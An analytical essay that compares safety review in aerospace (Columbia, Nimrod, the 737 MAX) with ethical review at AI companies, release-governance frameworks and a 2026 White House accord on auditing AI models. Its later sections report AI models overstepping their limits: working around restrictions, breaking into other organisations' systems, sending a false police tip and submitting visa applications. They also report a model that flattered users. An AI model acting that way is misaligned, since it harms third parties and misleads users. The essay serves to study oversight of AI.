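The design did not allow for foam strikes either, but NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. Cameras had recorded foam coming off the same part of the tank on six earlier flights, and all six crews had returned safely. That was weak evidence of safety, because even if each such loss of foam had a one in seven chance of destroying the shuttle, six crews in a row would survive about 40% of the time.

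Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Managers cancelled one request that had already reached the Defense Department and apologised because the engineers had not used the proper channels. The managers wanted to know who was asking for pictures and whether anyone had a "mandatory" need for them, but the engineers could not show such a need without the pictures.

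The engineers also ran a computer model of the damage, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. It predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles on the wing. The engineers assumed that the model overestimated the damage, and less of their doubt was passed on as the analysis moved up to managers. A 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting, where no one discussed the assumptions. The engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, whereas NASA normally required them to prove that a flight was safe.

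Safety staff attended these meetings but contributed nothing. One contractor asked a safety representative about the analysis, was told it was adequate, and asked nothing further. When asked about the pictures, the most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the shuttle's managers.

The board blamed the way NASA had organised safety work more than the people who kept quiet. The shuttle programme paid for its own safety staff, so the reviewers depended for their budget on the people they reviewed. One man held four safety roles across the programme, the space centre and headquarters, and had to give an independent view of his own work. NASA had also accepted too many risks for anyone to monitor. Its list of critical items contained 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers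 had not been reviewed in ten years.

Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The pictures might have saved them. In a study the board requested, NASA concluded that if it had known about the damage, another shuttle, Atlantis, could perhaps have reached the crew in time.

The board recommended a technical authority that would alone grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and get its funding directly from headquarters. NASA reorganised, and in June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both formally opposed launching Discovery because they thought foam could still come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out and overruled them. The two officials did not press the matter, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery came home safely. The reviewers still could not stop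 the launch, but their objection reached the administrator clearly and before the launch.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but that doesn't prove NASA's changes worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate, 22 flights in a row would succeed about two times in three without any improvement.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane of 1960s design, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a pipe as hot as 400°C, in a part of the plane where the crew could not fight a fire.

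The plane had a safety case, which British military rules had required since 2002. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why it had not prevented the fire, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Three organisations had worked on the safety case. BAE Systems, the plane's maker, was supposed to identify the hazards and judge how serious they were. It left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the hot pipe, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work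 without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod put a fairly junior person in charge of the project, did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire risk "tolerable".

All three believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They had also missed warnings from fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had come to seem normal, and from a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. The ministry was also trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. One former senior officer told the review that promotion had once depended on keeping aircraft airworthy, but by 2004 it depended on controlling costs.

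The safety case had an adviser, a list of hazards and several rounds of approval, so an auditor who checked whether each step had taken place would have passed it. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to examine how people had produced the document, not whether its conclusions were right. Two more organisations added little because, like the three reviewers who read the same incomplete file, they collected no facts of their own.

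The paperwork also did not protect the people who had approved it. The review significantly criticised ten individuals, including two at QinetiQ, and the list of open hazards was strong evidence against BAE. If a company produces a safety case mainly as a hedge against liability, an investigator is likely to read it more carefully than the company's own reviewers did.

Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crew's deaths. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, he said that the ministry should call safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming from the outset that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be short, written by the organisation itself and shaped by the people who fly and repair the plane. The government accepted 80 of his 84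 recommendations and set up an independent Military Aviation Authority in 2010. But in 2017 he was still warning that safety cases could give people a false sense of security.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify that a new airliner is safe, but the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part. Since the 1950s it has delegated some of the work to people employed by the manufacturers. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these people and they dealt directly with its engineers, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and its managers supervised them. The FAA had therefore given Boeing the kind of control over who does the checking that the researchers in Gujarat later took away from factory owners.

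When Boeing put larger engines on its 737, the plane handled differently in steep climbs, so the company added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

People inside Boeing knew about parts of this danger. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, yet Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within four. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Colleagues thought pilots would recognise the problem and switch the system off. Boeing later made the software more than four times as powerful, and important FAA officials did not know about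 the change.

The US House transportation committee described all this in its 2020 investigation and examined why Boeing's certification staff had not stopped it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to describe MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model.

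A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed. It told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The delegation of certification work to Boeing explains why the FAA knew too little at first, but it doesn't explain why an independent regulator let the plane keep flying after estimating the risk.

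FAA approval also gave Boeing little protection. Besides facing the shareholders' lawsuit over the board's lack of oversight, the company agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Approval based on incomplete information is a weak hedge against liability, because investigators will ask who left the information out.

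In 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with staff who do delegated work, and it ordered a panel of experts to examine the system. The panel included FAA officials and representatives of airlines, unions and other aerospace companies, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety and made 53 recommendations.

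The panel's findings show how hard it is to make a company's employees independent of it, though the panel did not study why any particular plane had crashed. Boeing had already reorganised its certification staff to protect them. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) explains that the panel thought the new arrangement was better but that managers could still retaliate, especially when ranking employees for pay rises and furloughs. Some staff doubted that they could report a problem safely. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

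Delegated certification has a better record than the MAX alone would suggest. Between February 2009 and April 2018, when manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work, no passenger died in an accident on a US airline. Company engineers know their aircraft better than any inspector could. Relying on them becomes risky when they find a problem that would cost their employer a lot of money and nobody outside the company is well placed to notice if they keep quiet.

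### Evidence that review prevents accidents

Like the reports on Wells Fargo and TD Bank, these inquiries do not show how often reviewers succeed. The Columbia board tried to correct for this by looking at organisations with good safety records, particularly the US Navy, which started the SUBSAFE programme after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. A submarine could not dive to its full depth until reviewers had recertified it, and project managers could not relax a requirement without approval from outside the project.

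The navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification. By 2003 its ships had accumulated more than 5,500 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. Independent review may explain this record, but the navy also replaced its older submarines with better ones, trained crews more thoroughly and spent generously. The board chose these programmes because they had done well, and it did not look for organisations with independent reviewers and bad records.

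The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It has its own laboratories and isn't responsible for launch dates or costs. Launches under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. But the figures came from the corporation's own briefing, and commercial companies may have been flying newer or less reliable rockets.

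Ordinary workplaces provide better evidence because there are many more of them. California's safety regulator chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. As in Gujarat, this rules out selection bias. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost sales or jobs.

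The inspectors worked for the state and could fine a company. A voluntary standard is closer to internal review. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, required a company to identify its hazards, set safety goals, train its staff and correct problems. An outside auditor certified that it had done so, though the company chose and paid the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment.

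Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel tested this standard in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024). They combined records from large certification companies with confidential US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They then compared changes in injuries at workplaces that became certified with changes at similar workplaces that did not. Certification was associated with about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses.

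Safer workplaces were also more likely to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have exaggerated the effect. Looking at changes over time avoids that problem, but, as with the banks, a new manager may have both applied for the certificate and replaced the dangerous machines. Employers also recorded the injuries themselves, and a company that wants to keep its certificate has a reason to leave some out. Training might instead raise the figures by teaching staff to record more injuries. Even so, this is much better evidence than the records of individual disasters, and the randomised study found an effect in the same direction.

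The result also contrasts with McKendall's finding that companies with more elaborate ethics programmes did not break fewer workplace-safety rules. Unlike a general ethics programme, the safety standard made companies list and fix particular hazards, and an outsider checked that they had. This suggests that an ethics office would do more good by looking for specific harms, such as the same patients waiting every time, than by promoting good values.

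### Where the comparison with ethical review holds

Ethical reviewers depend on their employers in the same ways as aerospace safety reviewers. If the clinic-software company pays for the ethics office out of the product team's budget, it repeats the arrangement that left NASA's safety staff so dependent. If the sales director has a say in an ethics owner's pay rise, the ethics owner is in the same position as Boeing's certification staff.

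The burden of proof also matters in corporate review, as it does in aerospace. Suppose a company reviews 100 projects, ten of them bad. In 70 cases the evidence is clear, and the reviewers correctly stop the four bad projects among them. In the other 30, which include the remaining six bad projects, nobody can tell which are bad. If reviewers must prove that a project is harmful, all 30 launch and six do damage. If the product team must prove that a project is safe, all 30 wait for more evidence, 24 of them needlessly. NASA had good reason to choose delay when seven lives were at stake. A software company might reasonably choose it for a feature that affects access to health care, but not for a new colour scheme.

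Normalisation of deviance is probably harder to notice in software than in a spacecraft. Engineers could see the scorched seals. A clinic patient who waits two hours and goes home may be recorded only as having missed her appointment. The software would then predict that she will miss the next one and double-book her again, so the harm would look like evidence that the predictions are accurate.

### Where it breaks down

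Engineers often agree in advance on what counts as failure. FAA guidance says that a failure likely to crash an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. It may be hard to establish whether a component meets that figure, but nobody argues that a crash might be acceptable because it helps the airline's other passengers. Ethical reviewers routinely have arguments of that kind. One may say that double-booking appointments is unfair to patients without cars, and another may answer that it lets clinics see more people, including poor patients who would otherwise wait weeks. Both may be right about the facts and still disagree about whether double-booking is acceptable.

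Tests can therefore settle engineering disputes in a way they cannot settle ethical ones. Many people at NASA doubted that foam could seriously damage the shuttle's wing. In July 2003 the Columbia investigators fired a piece of foam at a real wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across, which ended the argument. A trial at one clinic could show that patients who travel by bus wait 50 minutes longer on average, but the company would still have to judge whether that is acceptable in exchange for shorter waiting lists.

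Engineers also have accident records. Crashes are public, and independent investigators publish their causes, so one airline can learn from another's mistake. No agency investigates unfair software in this way, and a company that withdraws a harmful feature usually keeps the reasons to itself. Without a count of harms that companies and outsiders both accept, nobody can study ethical review the way Viswanathan and colleagues studied the safety standard.

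An aircraft manufacturer also loses heavily when one of its planes crashes, and the pilots die with the passengers. Many ethical harms fall entirely on people outside the company, and the company may even profit from the harm. An ethical reviewer therefore has fewer natural allies than a safety engineer and needs more formal protection, though companies usually give her less.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because engineering involves more judgement than it appears to. Many of NASA's hazard reports relied on phrases such as "believed" or on the success of earlier flights. Boeing's rating of the danger from MCAS depended on a guess about how fast a startled pilot would react. The ministry called the Nimrod's fire risk "tolerable", which is a judgement about how much danger an aircrew should accept that cannot be made by technical calculation alone.

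Ethical reviewers could still borrow the engineers' habit of setting a limit before anyone sees the results. If the clinic-software company decides before the trial that nobody may be double-booked more than three times a year, the sales director will find it harder to argue afterwards that five is normal. A technical authority's rule on waivers would also help, because the product team would have to ask someone outside the project for permission to exceed the limit and give its reasons in writing. The company would still have to decide whether three is fair, and it would do better to ask patients than to leave that to the engineers.

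## Whether ethical review changes decisions at AI companies

The clinic-software company could learn whether its ethics office matters by counting the features the office stopped or altered. Hardly anyone has done this at a real AI company, so researchers mostly rely on what employees tell them. A review that Deng and colleagues published in August 2026 covers 161 studies of people who build or review AI. More than 120 of the studies, about three in four, mention that companies often give responsible AI, the industry's name for ethical review and related work such as fairness testing, a lower priority than building and shipping products.

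Employees say reviewers have to work within the product team's timetable and budget, so they often have time for only a superficial test. They also say that managers assign engineers to building models first, and that senior people often push back when a review would cost money or delay a launch. In finance, recruitment and health care, companies tended to make fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software kit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

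Ethical review roles have nevertheless become more formal. Companies have set up oversight committees and written internal policies, and some now judge certain employees partly on the quality of their documentation. This rewards protecting the company from liability more than checking its decisions, because a reviewer can meet the target by writing a good file whether or not anyone changes the product.

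Employees in the review also said that the prospect of regulation helped greatly in winning money and staff, especially at companies with established legal departments. Companies often created policies and posts before a law took effect. The wish for protection from liability therefore helps to pay for reviewers. But employees in many studies thought that arguments based on profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

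Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 people on average, and only two were controlled experiments. People in most jobs think their work deserves more time and money, so their complaints are not a measure of how many harmful products were released. The details about deadlines and staffing are more useful, because an employee knows how many days she had for a test. Five of the nine researchers work for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a large review programme. This is a reason for some caution about the progress they report, but less about the neglect, which does not flatter the industry. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study the developers of the most powerful models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

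### Review boards with and without a vote

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people, most of whom built AI or worked with data, between July and September 2023. Eight said their organisation used a board to review algorithms.

| Sector | The board's power over a decision | How it measured success |
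| --- | --- | --- |
| Government | None | Not specified |
| Technology | None | Not yet decided |
| Health | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before deployment |
| Health | Unanimous vote | Not yet decided |
| Health | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews held and their outcomes |
| Health | None | Not specified |
| Finance | Approval by consensus | Findings that were overdue for a fix |
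| Finance | Approval by consensus | No public failures |

Three of the eight boards could only advise. The finance boards were the strongest because they approved models by consensus, so a single member could hold one up. They also reviewed every model, and looked more closely at riskier ones, whereas one of the health boards reviewed a model only if its developers asked, which they have little reason to do if they don't see a problem with it.

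Only one board counted the problems it caught before deployment. The finance board treated a lack of public failures as success, though luck or unnoticed harm could also explain it. By that measure, the clinic-software company's review would count as a success, because patients who wait two hours and go home rarely contact the press.

Hadley and colleagues concluded that boards were among the more effective forms of internal review. They based this on the opinions of interviewees who had worked with boards or would have liked to, some of whom they recruited at a conference on fairness in AI. Deng and colleagues, drawing on more studies, concluded that such boards were still fairly rare and often lacked clear authority or money.

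### Outside boards at Google and Axon

Google's 2019 AI ethics council shows how little an outside board may get to do. The company announced eight members on 26 March and planned four meetings for the year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. One member withdrew, and Google cancelled the council on 4 April before it had met. The employees changed Google's decision without having any formal role in ethical review. The council could only have given advice, so cancelling it removed no check on Google's products.

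Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and at first followed its advice. In 2019 the board advised against using face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine of the board's members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

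An advisory board therefore influenced Axon twice, once by giving advice and once by resigning. The resignations added to criticism that had already begun outside the company, and the members could not use that form of pressure again. The effect of their advice did not last either. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that scan for the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list. Axon might say that the technology had improved since 2019, and a company should be able to reconsider old advice, but an advisory board has no say in when the company does so, particularly after most of its members have left.

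### Projects that reviewers stopped or changed

Internal reviewers have sometimes turned down potentially profitable work. In September 2021, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported several cases. A financial firm had asked Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to, and Google staff thought the market could be worth billions of dollars a year. A committee voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past loans could repeat past discrimination. Google then decided to avoid deals about creditworthiness until it had dealt with that risk. IBM's ethics board rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. Microsoft approved software that imitates a person's voice, but set conditions, including proof that the person had consented.

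Prosecutors ask whether a compliance department has ever stopped a deal, and these cases meet that test. In Google's case, people in the business had wanted the deal, and refusing it cost the company money. But companies were willing to discuss these cases with a reporter, so the cases show that review can change decisions, not how often it does.

The Google committee worked from the company's published AI principles, which listed applications Google would not pursue, such as weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Google removed the list in February 2025. Reviewers can still object to a weapons contract, but they can no longer cite a rule against it. A company may control its reviewers' decisions by changing their rules, even if it never overrules them.

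Meta's automation of its risk reviews, which NPR reported in 2025, removed most of the reviewers from the decision. In October 2025 Meta also laid off more than 100 people in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks were replacing much of the manual work. Automation may improve some decisions, because software applies the same rule to every product team, while a person with 40 forms to read may approve most of them without thinking. But the software depends on the product team's answers. If the questionnaire asked about race and disability, the team behind the double-booking rule could truthfully answer that it used neither, and nobody would ask who had a car. No outsider has compared the products Meta launched before and after the change, so its effect on users is unknown.

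### Who can block a release

At the largest AI developers, senior managers decide whether to release a model. Each company has published a framework for handling the most serious risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The table combines 2024 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework with what Google published about its launch process in 2026.

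| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who could stop them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of employees | The chief executive or someone he appoints | A safety committee of the board, which can delay a release |
| Anthropic | Employees who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, which hears of the decision before the company goes ahead |
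| Google DeepMind | Employees who write a safety case | Internal bodies, including the Launch Review forum | The board of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | Internal experts | Senior managers | Meta's board |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power outside management. It has four members, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not work for the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority a condition of letting OpenAI restructure its business, so the company can't quietly abolish it.

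Anthropic's arrangement requires two people to agree, which helps only if they have different interests. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He understands the models better than most outsiders could, but he also helps run the research that produces them. A bank would have the same problem if its head of trading were also its chief risk officer. Meta's board can overrule its managers in principle, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and could replace directors who defied him.

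The companies also write their own frameworks and can weaken them. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan argued that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on. He may be right, but a limit that can be loosened when competitors press ahead helps reviewers least when their colleagues most want to launch.

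### What happened to warnings inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies can bypass a review board even when it has formal authority. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, and major releases needed its approval. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without going to the board first. The *New York Times* reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first disputing it. The company said that the board approved the tests later, but by then the board could no longer prevent any harm to the people in them.

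In another case, OpenAI heard a warning about a model and released it anyway. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Before the launch, some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, a warning about as vague as the Thiokol engineer's remark that the cold was "away from goodness". But the automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that launching had been the wrong call, and promised to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the numbers were good.

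A more serious case came to light in September 2026. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about safety problems months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, people inside the company knew about the problems but lacked the authority or allies to act on them.

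Several safety staff left in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged the current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

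Robinson's resignation is useful evidence because writing safety reports gave him a good view of how the company used them. But readers cannot tell from a resignation how many objections the company accepted, and colleagues who stayed may have won arguments that he lost. OpenAI's reply would be more persuasive if it had named a release that the company had slowed. Resigning also weakens the check, since the company loses someone willing to object. Whether resigning is worth that loss depends mostly on whether the person was winning any arguments before leaving.

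The clearest recent change in a company's behaviour came from an internal investigation at Anthropic. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

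The suspension covered every internal evaluation, including those that had caused no trouble, and made it harder for the company to test how its models behave on the real internet. A company that only wanted a record of concern could have stopped at the report. But the investigation came after the harm, and the Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the false tip unacceptable. Anthropic was also under outside pressure. It had already disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached third-party systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A State Department spokesman said a test model had submitted visa applications, which prompted the first action by President Trump's new AI task force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force soon told developers to report such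 incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have suspended access without that attention. The decision also concerned how the company tests its models, so it is little evidence of whether reviewers could have held back a product.

### The White House Accord

After this run of incidents, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control and audit for their most advanced models, and in December they agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

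| Layer | Nearest part of the three lines model | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use | First line: the people who build and run the product | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found | A mixture of the second line and internal audit | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
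| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | None; it checks all three lines from outside | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of directors that hears from the control teams and the auditors | The board, to which internal audit reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord improves on the three lines model by having an outsider check the work. But its internal team has a weaker role than a bank's second line, which sets limits on the risks that traders can take. The team checks that the controls operate as intended, so the people who build the models may still decide how strict the controls should be. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could fill part of this gap if the standards include limits.

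Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies have promised only to aim for the first meeting of the board committee.

Each company also chooses its own auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an audit firm might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so stricter rules could bring her business, but her objection is sound because a developer that dislikes a finding can hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties and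 state what they left out of an assessment.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that companies face no penalty for missing a date. Basu reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility that the measures might become law.

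Nobody gains a new legal power to stop a release. The auditor reports what it finds, and the developer decides whether to fix the problem or restrict the model. The board committee comes closest, because it is supposed to make sure the company deals with the problems and could insist on a delay, but directors could already overrule their managers. The federal government has no veto either. In June 2026 Trump set up a separate, voluntary scheme under which developers can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of advocates sent in September, asks the president to publish the scheme's rules.

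The accord could still have some force indirectly. If an auditor warns a Delaware company's directors in writing and they do nothing, the warning could support a shareholders' claim that the directors failed in their duty of oversight. A company that copied its promises into its published California framework could be fined for breaking them. And a company that publicly promised an independent check, then hired an auditor that would defer to it, would be open to the kind of accusation that Meta faced in New Mexico.

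The accord may help a company's lawyers sooner than it helps its reviewers. An outside report can serve as evidence of care as soon as it arrives, but it checks the company's decisions only if somebody delays a release because of it. The record of American banks is discouraging, since those that set up risk committees because a law required them did not become noticeably safer. The main reason to expect better from the accord is its outside auditor. Outside inspections reduced injuries in California's workplaces, but those inspectors worked for the state and could impose fines.

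### Why prevented harms stay out of sight

Most of the cases above are failures, but one would expect that even if ethical review worked well. Suppose the clinic-software company grows until it plans 1,000 projects a year, of which 50 would do harm, and one in five harmful products causes a public scandal. If its reviewers stop 40 of the 50, ten launch and two become scandals. If they stop only five, 45 launch and nine become scandals. In either case, a journalist would find that every product behind a scandal had passed review. A journalist who knew of only two scandals would find it hard to tell whether the reviewers were excellent or poor without knowing how many projects they had stopped.

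The number of scandals at a company is a poor measure of its ethical review, because outsiders don't know how many harmful projects the company planned and they scrutinize some companies more closely than others. A famous developer with two scandals might have better ethical review than a firm with no scandals and no press coverage.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about the projects they stop. Announcing one would reveal to competitors what the company had been working on and to the public that it had considered something harmful. It might also embarrass a client who had asked for the project. If a similar product later hurt someone, the announcement could become evidence against the company. Some of the best results of ethical review leave nothing to announce, because a manager who expects hard questions from the ethics office may drop an idea before writing it down.

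Even reviewers with strong formal powers may not disclose how they use them. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

When companies do describe projects they refused, they choose which ones. A company that turned down three projects in ten years can describe three refusals, and so can a company that turned down 300. Each will probably also choose refusals that cost little or made it look principled. Microsoft's annual count of its reviews is harder to report selectively, but the count would be the same if none of the reviews had changed anything.

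Some failures are also missing from the record. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It released employees from these agreements after the news site Vox reported on them. Employees who leave other companies quietly may have signed similar agreements, and harms like the clinic patients' long waits rarely reach a reporter. The number of hidden failures is unknown, so nobody can correct for hidden successes by adding a fixed allowance.

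Comparing a company with itself avoids some of these problems. When Meta automated most of its reviews, it could have kept human reviewers for a random tenth of the low-risk projects and checked a year later which group had caused more complaints. It could still do this, and could publish the result without revealing any unreleased product. The auditors that the six companies hire under the accord could similarly ask for a list of every release that changed or was delayed after a reviewer objected, and publish only the total. Outsiders would then at least know whether any release had changed or been delayed after an objection, and Kolter would not have to name any model his committee had held back.
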